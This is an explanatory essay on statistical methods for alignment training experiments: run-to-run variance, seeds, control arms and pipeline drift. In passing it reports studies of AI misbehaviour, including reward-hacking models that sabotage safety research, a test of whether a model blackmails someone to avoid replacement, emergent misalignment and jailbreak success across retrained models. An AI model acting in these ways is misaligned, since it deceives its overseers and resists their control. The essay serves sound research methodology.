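# Hypothesis testing when every baseline sample costs a full training run

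## Why the training run is the sample

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it tests changes to training. For example, a researcher removes certain documents from a language model's training text, or rewards different answers, and then measures whether the trained model deceives its users or breaks its rules less often. Hypothesis testing is the branch of statistics used to assess whether such a difference could have come about by chance. Its usual tools work best with dozens or hundreds of independent observations. In a training experiment, each independent observation is an entire trained model, and a study seldom has more than a handful.

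The reason is the amount of compute each run takes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI systems that their models were trained on, and reported that each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One run would take more than two years on a single chip, and a study comparing two groups of five runs would take 200,000 chip-hours.

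### The terms of a comparison

A training run is one complete execution of a training pipeline, and it produces one model. The intervention is the change to data, reward, prompts or procedure whose effect the researcher wants to know. Runs under the same condition form an arm, and the simplest study has two arms: baseline runs without the intervention and treated runs with it. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models with different scores. The run-to-run standard deviation measures how much these scores typically vary.

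König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of an intervention as the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it. This is a difference between two long-run averages, and the study has only a few draws from each. König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe, but if a claim should still hold when someone else trains with a new seed, the average has to run over seeds as well.

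The null hypothesis is that the intervention has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a significant result is a false positive, and a valid test at this threshold produces one at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. More observations increase power, but they are difficult to collect in a training study because each one requires a full training run.

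Suppose there are six runs, three per arm, and the intervention does nothing. The labels "baseline" and "treated" are then arbitrary, and shuffling them among the six scores would leave the data exactly as probable as before. Runs with this property are called exchangeable. Exchangeability requires that the runs differ only in their random choices and their labels. If the baseline models came from an older version of the code, shuffling the labels would also mix up the code versions.

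### Two models, or two ways of training

Suppose one baseline model picks the misaligned answer on 34% of 5,000 test questions and one treated model picks it on 30%. A researcher can conclude that these two models differ while knowing next to nothing about whether the training change lowers the rate.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, the particular model somebody tested, and the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, a Google language model, and most of them relied on a few released copies. To let others study the procedure, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies that differed only in initial weights and data order.

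In the example, having only 5,000 questions gives the four-point gap a standard error of 0.93 points. The gap is more than four standard errors wide, and a test on the questions gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the two models differ. But if retraining alone moves the score with a standard deviation of 4 points, two baseline runs would differ by four points or more nearly half the time. The gap would then be almost no evidence about the training change.

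Sometimes only the finished models matter. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a hospital about to use an algorithm cares how that trained algorithm performs, not how models from other runs of the same training method might have performed. A developer choosing which of two finished models to release is in the same position. But anyone who wants to recommend a training method needs to know how its results vary from run to run.

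### What more test items can buy

The error in an arm's average score has two parts. One comes from the runs. The other is evaluation noise, the variation in one fixed model's measured score that comes from the choice of test items, prompts and sampled answers. For an arm with n runs and m items per run,

variance of the arm's mean = (run variance) / n + (evaluation variance per item) / (n × m)

The number of items appears only in the second term. Suppose each arm has three runs, the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points (a variance of 16), and the misalignment rate is near 30%. A single yes-or-no answer at that rate has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 2,100 in squared percentage points.

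| Runs per arm | Items per run | Variance from runs | Variance from evaluation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 5.33 | 1.40 | 2.59 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5.33 | 0.14 | 2.34 points |
| 3 | unlimited | 5.33 | 0 | 2.31 points |
| 6 | 500 | 2.67 | 0.70 | 1.83 points |

Ten times as many items shrink the error by a tenth. Beyond that, there is almost nothing left to gain. Doubling the runs cuts it by 29%. (For the difference between two such arms, multiply each standard error by the square root of two.)

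The balance depends on the input values. If the run-to-run standard deviation were half a point, increasing the test set from 500 to 5,000 items would cut the standard error from 1.22 points to 0.47, and the extra items would be worth buying.

The formula also assumes that evaluation noise is independent across runs, but in most studies all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers every run's score, and adding runs does not average this out. Much of this shared error cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm's average score from the other's. The difference can still mislead if the intervention happens to work better on these questions than on others of the same kind.

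Sellam and colleagues show how much that remainder can matter. They compared two ways of using counterfactual data, text with the gendered pronouns swapped, to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs per arm and a test covering 60 occupations. To see how much the result varied, they resampled both the runs and the test items with replacement, which gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the runs gave 0.005, and resampling only the items gave 0.053. Leaving out either source of variation made the evidence look stronger than it was, and with so many runs and so few occupations, leaving out the items distorted the result more. Alignment studies usually have thousands of items and only one or two runs.

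In that setup, a test that accounts only for variation between items gives more false positives as items are added, because its error bar shrinks towards zero while the differences between runs stay the same size. With one run per arm, no true effect, and the 4-point spread from before, a two-sided test would return a false positive about 37% of the time on 500 items and about 75% of the time on 5,000.

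### Retrained copies that tested as different

Bosma and colleagues measured this failure on three published algorithms for medical scans. They retrained the algorithms that detect prostate cancer and pancreatic cancer seven times each, and retrained the third, which estimates whether lung nodules are malignant, ten times. The data stayed the same, and only the random parts of training varied: initial weights, data sampling and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Each run produced an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks that pool their predictions, which already reduces some of the random variation.

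They then compared the copies with one another using the paired bootstrap, a standard test in the field. It draws test cases at random with replacement, scores both models on the same draw, repeats this many times and counts how often one model scores higher. Since both models came from the same pipeline, the null hypothesis about the training method was true by construction, and 5% of the p-values should have fallen below 0.05. Instead, 26 of 174 (15%) did. Three fell below 0.001, about 17 times the expected number.

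The bootstrap resamples patients but not training runs, so its error bar leaves out how much a retrained copy's score would differ from the original's. Under the null hypothesis, the runs were exchangeable but the individual predictions were not, because all of a model's predictions share the random variation from its training run. The size of the error fits this explanation. If scores are roughly normal, a 15% rate means that the true spread of the differences was about 1.6 times the bootstrap's estimate. At that ratio, 7% of p-values should fall below 0.01, and Bosma and colleagues found 6.9%.

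The 15% is less precise than the 174 comparisons suggest, because they include each pair twice, once in each direction, and all come from 24 trained ensembles. The authors' 95% interval, from 10% to 20%, is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent. A second count, over the 270 individual networks that made up the ensembles, gave 16%, although those networks also differed somewhat in their training data. The mechanism is still not in doubt. When the authors instead simulated a test that shuffles whole-run scores between two arms of ten runs, 4.7% of the p-values fell below 0.05.

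### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Papers on language models often report results "over three seeds". These can be training seeds, each used to train a separate model, or evaluation seeds, which change only the answers sampled from one finished model. Three evaluation seeds therefore give three measurements of a single training run.

Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) warn in *Projected Distillation* that scores vary roughly fifty times as much between training seeds as between resampled answers from one checkpoint. Their method trains a model on minimally corrected versions of its own wrong answers. Training runs with three different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Resampling answers from one checkpoint typically moved the score by about 0.006.

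These figures are not quite comparable. The 0.006 is a standard error over three evaluation seeds, while the three scores are raw results with a standard deviation of 0.24. Comparing standard errors gives a ratio of about 23, or about 46 with the smaller error of 0.003 reported for the first checkpoint on this test. Resampling answers also keeps the 500 problems fixed, so the 0.006 leaves out the error from the choice of problems. That error is about 0.022 for a score near 0.6, and the standard deviation between runs was about 11 times as large.

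Another reason not to apply the factor of fifty elsewhere is that it may come mostly from one run that went wrong on one test. On a different held-out set of MATH problems, Deshmukh and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.006 across three training seeds for the same method and model, which is hard to reconcile with a run at 0.311.

That run matters for the study's own claims, though. Its checkpoint scored 0.749 on MATH-500, compared with 0.709 for the untrained model. This looks like a clear gain, many standard errors wide if the standard error is computed over evaluation seeds, but Deshmukh and colleagues present it as only suggestive. The other two runs scored below the untrained model.

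The ratio of training-seed spread to evaluation-seed spread varies between papers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports spreads of 12% to 43% of the mean score across training seeds, against at most 5% when only the evaluation seed changed. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the two spreads were about equal, at 0.3 points across three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points across evaluation seeds. Researchers therefore have to measure the ratio for their own pipeline and test.

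Evaluation seeds can also understate evaluation noise itself. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, tested one model three times and found that its scores varied by less than half a point. The model used greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable next token, so little could vary between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* therefore does not use that figure to compare models, because it leaves out the choice of test items, which the paper considers the dominant uncertainty in benchmark scores.

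An error bar for item sampling leaves out the variation from retraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, gives ±3.4 percentage points as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test and puts the variation from retraining at roughly twice that. Its authors had been comparing recipes on single runs, but came to regard the scores of repeated identical runs as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", against which every claimed effect has to stand out.

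### Counting runs

In practice, the sample size is the number of training runs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for particular skills and later restored it. They state the rule in their methods: "The unit of replication is a training run from one initialization seed." They count snapshots of a run as repeated measurements of it, and their statistical fits account for the chance effects those snapshots share. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) follows the same rule and uses the usual name for breaking it, pseudoreplication, which means treating many measurements of one network as though they were many networks. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which trains models on false facts, likewise does not count repeated test boards within a training unit as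 new training replications.

Counting each training run as one sample shows how little evidence a study has, but it doesn't add any. Marosi and Antal have three to five seeds per size for most of their small models. At 7 billion parameters, they have two seeds for one of their main experiments and a single run for the model trained after they filtered most of the Rust programming language out of its training text.

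## Choosing control runs that isolate the intervention

The gap between two arms includes the effect of everything that differs between them. If the treated runs also trained for longer or used newer code, the gap includes those effects too, and adding runs makes the estimate more precise without removing them. A control arm should therefore match the treated arm in everything except the intervention. When some things cannot all be matched at once, the researcher has to choose which to match.

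### What the two arms must share

Many alignment interventions add a stage of training to an existing model. If the result is compared only with the model before that stage, a method that preserves the starting quality can look harmless, even if ordinary training on the same budget would have improved the model. In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) adapted small language models to pass text through some of their layers twice, then compared the results with both the starting checkpoint and the same checkpoint after ordinary continued training. Before each branch, they restored the same weights, random state, position in the data and state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), so all arms began from the same point.

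The arms should also get the same amount of training, but that can mean equal compute, equal steps or equal text. At equal compute, Shen and Li's control, ordinary training, ran for 5,120 updates, while their joint training of both paths ran for 2,925 because each joint update took more compute. The control was therefore trained on 75% more text.

The choice of control run can change the size of the measured effect. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) measured how far learning a second language shifts a model's representation of English concepts. Its bilingual models trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on another language. An English-only control can match either the 1,500 English steps or the 3,000 total steps, but not both. When the bilingual and control runs shared their English documents, the median shift beyond ordinary seed variation was 0.16 against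 the shorter control and 0.53 against the longer one. With separate documents, the figures were 0.18 and 0.32. The shorter control measures the effect of adding a second language to a fixed amount of English, while the longer one measures the effect of replacing half the English. Someone who adds alignment documents to a training set must likewise choose whether to lengthen training or displace other text.

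The data order for each run also has to be chosen deliberately. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss (the model's prediction error) had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the initial weights did. Taken at face value, these figures imply that runs with the same data order share an offset, which varies between orders with a standard deviation of about 0.003. This estimate is rough because each figure comes from five runs, but an offset shared by a whole arm does not average out, however many runs the arm has. It is safer to draw a new order for every run in both arms, or to use the same set of orders in each.

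Unequal tuning is harder to spot because it happens before the reported runs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Tuning only the AdamW baseline's learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, none of the new optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also flip late in training as the learning rate fell, so runs have to finish their schedules before they can be compared.

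Tuning one arm more than the other can produce a gap between them even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a researcher tries five settings for the treated arm and keeps the best run, but trains the baseline once. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points, the best of five equivalent runs will on average score about 4.7 points above the mean. Both arms need the same number of tries, and the final comparison needs fresh runs at the chosen settings.

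The control and intervention runs need the same software for training and scoring, because a software change can alter results without warning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small network drafts text for a larger model to accept or reject. The acceptance rate fell from about 0.283 to 0.0005 under a later version of the serving software, with no error message. The original launch settings had been lost, so the fall could not be attributed to the update alone. Scores can also vary when nothing breaks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found notably different scores when it ran the same model on five computing clusters, and again when it switched evaluation frameworks.

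### Three controls and the claims they support

Suppose the intervention is a stage of training on documents about well-behaved AI systems. It could change the alignment score through the effect of extra training on any documents (E), the effect of training on the topic of AI alignment (T), and the gain from showing AI behaving well (D). Training on documents about badly behaved AI would also have effects E and T, but the bad behaviour would lower the score by some amount D′. If these effects are additive, comparing the intervention with each of three possible control arms gives a different result.

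| Control arm | Treated minus control | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | E + T + D | Adding this stage changes the score |
| Placebo: equal training on unrelated documents | T + D | The subject or direction of the documents matters |
| Reversed: equal training on misaligned documents | D + D′ | The direction of the documents matters |

A developer deciding whether to add the stage needs the first row and the stage's cost, while a researcher explaining the change needs the other rows. The reversed control often gives the largest difference, which helps when runs are few, but it can't show whether the aligned documents helped or the misaligned ones did harm.

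A placebo in a training experiment keeps the form of the intervention but removes its content. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a model to classify text using labels with written explanations attached. Replacing the explanations with random tokens still gave better results than fine-tuning on labels alone, and coherent explanations did better still. Without the random-token arm, the authors would have credited the whole gain to the reasoning in the explanations. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, set a stricter rule in advance. An intervention had to beat every placebo that kept the number of examples, their surface form and the hyperparameters but shuffled the content. Otherwise, the authors attributed any gain to form.

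The right placebo depends on the intervention. For reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, a placebo can assign rewards at random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did this and found no improvement with random rewards, while real rewards cut the share of answers that skipped the requested format from 24% to 2.5%. For data selection, a placebo can be a random sample of the same size. In the same study, training on 15,607 examples picked for the structure of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number picked at random gave 69.0. The near-tie removed the evidence for the selection method but didn't show that selection is useless, because retraining alone could move scores by more than seven points.

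Experiments on inoculation prompting need a placebo control run, in which an irrelevant line is added to the training prompts. Inoculation prompting adds a line that requests an unwanted behaviour or calls it acceptable, so that the model will not show the behaviour when the line is absent. Any fixed line might have some of this effect, because the model could learn to misbehave only when it sees that line. Anthropic tried irrelevant changes to the training prompts and found a much smaller effect, which suggests that the meaning of the line matters as well as its presence.

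### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (March 2026), includes two of the three controls. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose the aligned action, another trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. Both sets of documents came from Tice and colleagues. All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which included RL but no safety training, and ended up with similar general capabilities.

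The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI scenarios, the model given aligned documents scored highest, followed by the one without midtraining and then the one given misaligned documents. The gaps were narrower on textbook questions, which were slightly further from the training material. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the models showed no consistent order and their averages did not differ significantly.

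The seven chat tests gave the most surprising pattern. Both midtrained models scored at least as high as the model without midtraining on all seven, and substantially higher on two. The model trained on *misaligned* documents did best on one of those two, which measured concern for human well-being. The model trained on aligned documents did best on the other, which tested whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The two midtrained models scored about the same on the remaining five.

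If the effect depended on the documents' direction, the misaligned ones should have lowered these scores. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient to the model, which in the table's terms means a large T and a small D. But the experiment has no placebo arm, so it can't separate T from E. The cause could be the subject of the documents or simply 340 million tokens of any synthetic fiction and articles. A fourth arm, trained on the same kinds of documents about something unrelated to AI, would help distinguish these explanations.

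Three single runs also can't establish the pattern itself. If midtraining made no difference to the chat scores, the run without it would still come last one time in three. The seven tests aren't independent evidence, because a run that happened to come out less aligned would probably do worse on most of them. No arm was repeated, so the experiment can't estimate the run-to-run standard deviation. If it were 4 points, the average of the two midtrained runs minus the third would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and gaps of nearly 10 points would not be surprising.

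The expected order on the multiple-choice questions would occur by chance one time in six. It is still more believable than the chat results, because Tice and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction in their own models. The surprising chat pattern is a good reason to run the missing arm. The lack of a clear difference on the agent tests is similarly weak evidence of no effect, since the same noise could hide an effect of several points.

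### Baselines from earlier studies

Baseline runs don't depend on the intervention, so a lab can reuse them across studies, and some are public. For example, *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine pretraining runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. If a researcher can afford six new runs, splitting them into three treated and three baseline runs gives a difference whose standard error is 0.82 times the run-to-run standard deviation. Using all six as treated runs and comparing them with ten public baselines reduces the standard error to 0.52 times that standard deviation.

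When a design borrows old baseline runs to compare with new treated runs, the two sets are no longer exchangeable if the code, the hardware or the pipeline's data order has changed in between. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points, the borrowed design has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the newer set-up shifts scores by just 2 points, a test at the 5% level will return a false positive about 16% of the time. Adding runs raises that rate, because the standard error shrinks while the shift stays the same.

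Reusing an old baseline's seed does not make a new treated run its matched pair. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a released model twice on their own hardware, with the original initial weights and data order, and compared which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on each copy. The copies resembled the original and each other barely more than runs with different seeds did. The randomness that remains when the seed is fixed does not by itself break exchangeability, but a new set-up does if it changes the average score or the spread.

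If the lab has kept its baseline models, it can easily remove drift in the evaluation by scoring them again alongside the treated ones. Drift in training calls for new baseline runs. For software testing, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends keeping the baseline in working order and rerunning at least a sample of it with each new comparison. A single new baseline run will expose a broken pipeline but not a small shift. With the same 4-point standard deviation, comparing one new run with ten old ones would reveal only a drift of about 8 points or more.

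It is better to have both old and new runs in each arm. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training objectives, at first with one run each on four GPUs. It later added two runs per arm on two GPUs, with a slightly newer version of the code, so each arm had one old run and two new ones. Any shift that the new setup caused equally in both arms widened the spread within each arm but cancelled out of the difference between them. On the main score, the old runs were within 0.0015 of the average of the new ones, while the arms differed by 0.042 to 0.050.

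Medical platform trials have the same problem. They test several treatments against a shared control group and add treatments over time. A treatment's non-concurrent controls are the patients who joined the control group before that treatment entered the trial. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) found that including them increases power but can introduce bias if outcomes change over time. A statistical model can correct for this change if the change affects all arms equally and is additive on the model's scale. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) also considers Bayesian methods that give earlier controls less weight the more those controls differ from the concurrent ones.

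These methods require the trial to keep recruiting control patients, so a lab with only old baselines and new treated runs cannot estimate the drift. The correction can also fail when results influence which runs continue. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) found that stopping arms early for lack of benefit can raise the false-positive rate even without drift, because the weight on the earlier controls then depends on the other arms' results.

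### Which population a test over seeds covers

If the controls are sound and the test is significant, the result applies to new runs that differ only in the factors the researcher let vary. Shen and Li tested each method six times, with three data orders on each of two pretrained models. They describe these as repetitions within two parent models, "not six independent pretraining runs".

Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training seeds per run, for a total of 150 models. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in jailbreak success rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the intervals around all three figures were wide. Repeating only the post-training would therefore capture about a fifth of that variance.

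If both arms start from the same pretrained model, much of the remaining variation cancels out of the difference between them. But the effect of an intervention may still depend on the pretrained model, so a finding that holds for one model can fail for another pretrained with a different seed. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one for a given model stayed the best in 67% of comparisons when only the post-training seed changed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed.

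Work on inoculation prompting shows the same difficulty across laboratories. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that allowed reward hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task. The models then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research, and inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies the researchers tried. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work with openly available models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) then found that reward-hacking models trained with the inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

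Of the latter two studies, Jose and Stastny's provides stronger evidence because they trained five runs per condition, while Golechha, Black and Bloom trained one run for each of six prompt wordings. With single runs, it is hard to tell an ineffective prompt from an unlucky run, so the negative result is weak evidence even about its own pipeline. The studies also used different models (70 billion parameters for Jose and Stastny, 7 billion for Golechha, Black and Bloom), environments and training settings, any of which could explain the disagreement. Five more runs in each pipeline would show whether the results conflict, but not why.

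Jose and Stastny state that they used one base model and one environment. In their main experiment, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then ran RL four times. The resulting models were more misaligned than reward hackers trained without the documents, with a p-value of 0.008 when each run counted as one observation. However, the four runs also appear to share a single document-trained model. If so, only the RL stage was repeated, and the document training and the corpus each have a sample size of one.

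To support a broader claim, a researcher has to repeat the experiment across pipelines. Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation and τ (tau) the standard deviation of the true effect from one pipeline to another. With k pipelines and n runs per arm in each,

variance of the average effect = τ² / k + 2s² / (k × n)

With s = 4 points, τ = 3 points and six runs per arm, the standard error for the effect across pipelines is 3.8 points if all the runs use one pipeline, and 2.9 points if they are split evenly across three. Both designs use the same compute if the pipelines require equal compute per run, though each pipeline needs its own tuning and matched controls. Adding runs to a single pipeline cannot reduce the error below 3 points, because it does not reduce the τ term.

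## Measuring how much identical runs differ

The calculations so far used a known run-to-run standard deviation, usually 4 points. In a real study, the researcher has to estimate it, most directly by training the baseline several times with new seeds and measuring the spread of the scores. This should happen before any intervention is tested, because the spread determines which effects the study can detect.

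*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the August 2026 study that fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, measured the variation between identical runs only after building five additional training corpora. Accuracy had hardly moved, and for several weeks the researchers blamed the corpus, but none of the new ones helped. They then retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, and the score moved by more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. This invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

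### What to vary between repeats

A seed changes only the choices that the code ties to it, so a paper should list those choices. In the Greek study, the seed set the order of the training data and the starting weights of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. The corpus, hyperparameters and test questions stayed the same, and the models answered with greedy decoding, so sampling added no variation to the scores.

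In many alignment studies a model writes the training documents, and generating them again would give a different dataset. This source of variation between runs is easy to overlook. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that it can matter. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, and found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Each repeat needs a freshly generated dataset if the claim is about a way of generating data, but the dataset can stay fixed if the claim is about one published dataset.

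Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model trains on answers it samples along the way. In the Greek study, all four RL arms used the same seed and data order. This removes some accidental differences between the arms but doesn't measure RL's run-to-run standard deviation.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. These tiny differences can grow. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make two runs differ as much as changing the seed does, though the result depended on how long training lasted.

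This sensitivity also means that the effects of the different sources of randomness don't simply add together, so it is usually best to vary all the sources at once.

Where the evaluation samples its answers, the scores also contain evaluation noise. The researcher can score one trained model several times and subtract:

run-to-run variance = variance of the scores across runs − variance of repeated scores of one model

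### Three runs of the Greek model

The score in the Greek study is the average of three parts: mathematics, commonsense and logic. The three repeats came out as follows.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The mean of the average scores is 73.8. The squared deviations from it are 5.9, 25.7 and 6.9, which sum to 38.5. Dividing that sum by 2 (the number of runs minus one) gives a variance of 19.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 4.4 points.

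That estimate is itself very uncertain. If scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the sum of squared deviations divided by the true variance follows a chi-square distribution, here with 2 degrees of freedom. Such a quantity lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of samples. Solving for the true standard deviation gives the interval:

lower limit = √(38.5 / 7.38) = 2.3 points

upper limit = √(38.5 / 0.0506) = 28 points

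The same calculation for other numbers of runs shows how quickly the upper limit comes down.

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for an estimate of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 2.0 to 140 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 28 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

Three runs can therefore rule out small noise but not large noise. Even at the lower limit of 2.3 points, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a gap of one or two points between single runs is very weak evidence of a real difference. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from three runs falls below the true value 63% of the time, so a study planned around it will more often than not allow for too little noise.

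The Greek study treats any effect smaller than the range of the three scores, 7.7 points, as noise. The range is poorly suited as a threshold because it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten. It is also too lenient here. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about a fifth of the time, and a test at the 5% level would require a gap above 12.2 points.

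Some other measurements were more reliable across the three seeds. Every run reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The standard deviation of length is 7% of its mean, slightly more than the 6% for accuracy, although the study presents length as a stable measure. Length is still usable because a run-to-run standard deviation is large or small only relative to the change a researcher hopes to detect, and the base model wrote about 1,010 words.

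### When one run in three fails

The chi-square interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, and the Greek scores may not be. Two are almost identical and the third is nearly 8 points lower. The authors suspect that a run occasionally fails, losing both its logic score and its ability to follow the answer format. Among three scores drawn from a normal distribution, two would be this close together, relative to the range of all three, only about 4% of the time. This suggests that the scores aren't normally distributed, but the evidence is weaker than the 4% implies because the pattern prompted the calculation.

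The logic answers provide better evidence. The correct answer to each question is true, false or unknown, and the logic score is the average of the success rates on these three classes. In one arm, changing the seed cut the success rate on "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model started to answer "unknown" instead. It did not change the other two rates. This 67-point fall lowers the logic score by 22 points and the overall average by 7.5. If this is the arm in the table, the switch to "unknown" explains nearly the whole gap.

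If a third of runs fail in this way and the rest score about 76.3, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by nearly 8 points 44% of the time and by almost nothing otherwise. A standard deviation describes neither case well. Three pilot runs will also miss the failures 30% of the time. Scores of 76.2, 76.3 and 76.4 would give a standard deviation of 0.1 and a chi-square interval from 0.05 to 0.6, and the researcher would conclude that the pipeline is extremely stable. If only one run in ten failed, three pilot runs would miss the failures 73% of the time.

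The failure rate is also uncertain, since one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. It is sensible to publish every run's score alongside the standard deviation and to check the outputs for signs of a failed run, such as the missing answer lines here. An intervention might even change how often runs fail, which would itself be an effect.

### Spread in safety measures

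Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. To test how repeatable that finding is, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on each of two general instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four epochs, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds.

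If scores are normally distributed, a range of 9 points among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Some of that is probably evaluation noise, since the widest gap seems to come from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. But with 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, answer sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, which would leave a run-to-run standard deviation of at least 3.3. The 9-point range was the widest among many combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so the typical spread was smaller.

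Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its starting point, so the main finding held despite the noise, but finer comparisons did not. Raising the temperature increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated scores of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so the evaluation noise of a base model is a poor estimate of the noise in fine-tuned ones.

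In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, the team that first reported the effect warned early on that its strength differs between models fine-tuned in exactly the same way, and recommended training "at least a couple models for every training setup". Repeats were cheap, at about $32 for one fine-tuning run of GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed that advice across 12 open models. With each of two seeds, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how far the answers to 240 unrelated prompts departed from aligned behaviour on a 10-point scale. Seven models showed no significant effect on either seed. The other five gave these differences:

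| Model | Effect with the first seed | Effect with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

All ten differences are in the same direction, so the five models disagree less than Schreiber and Goldstein suggest when they call the effect consistent in the first two and inconsistent in the other three. Moderate noise around a real effect of 1 or 2 points would produce this mixture of results. Each significance test also covers only one pair of trained models.

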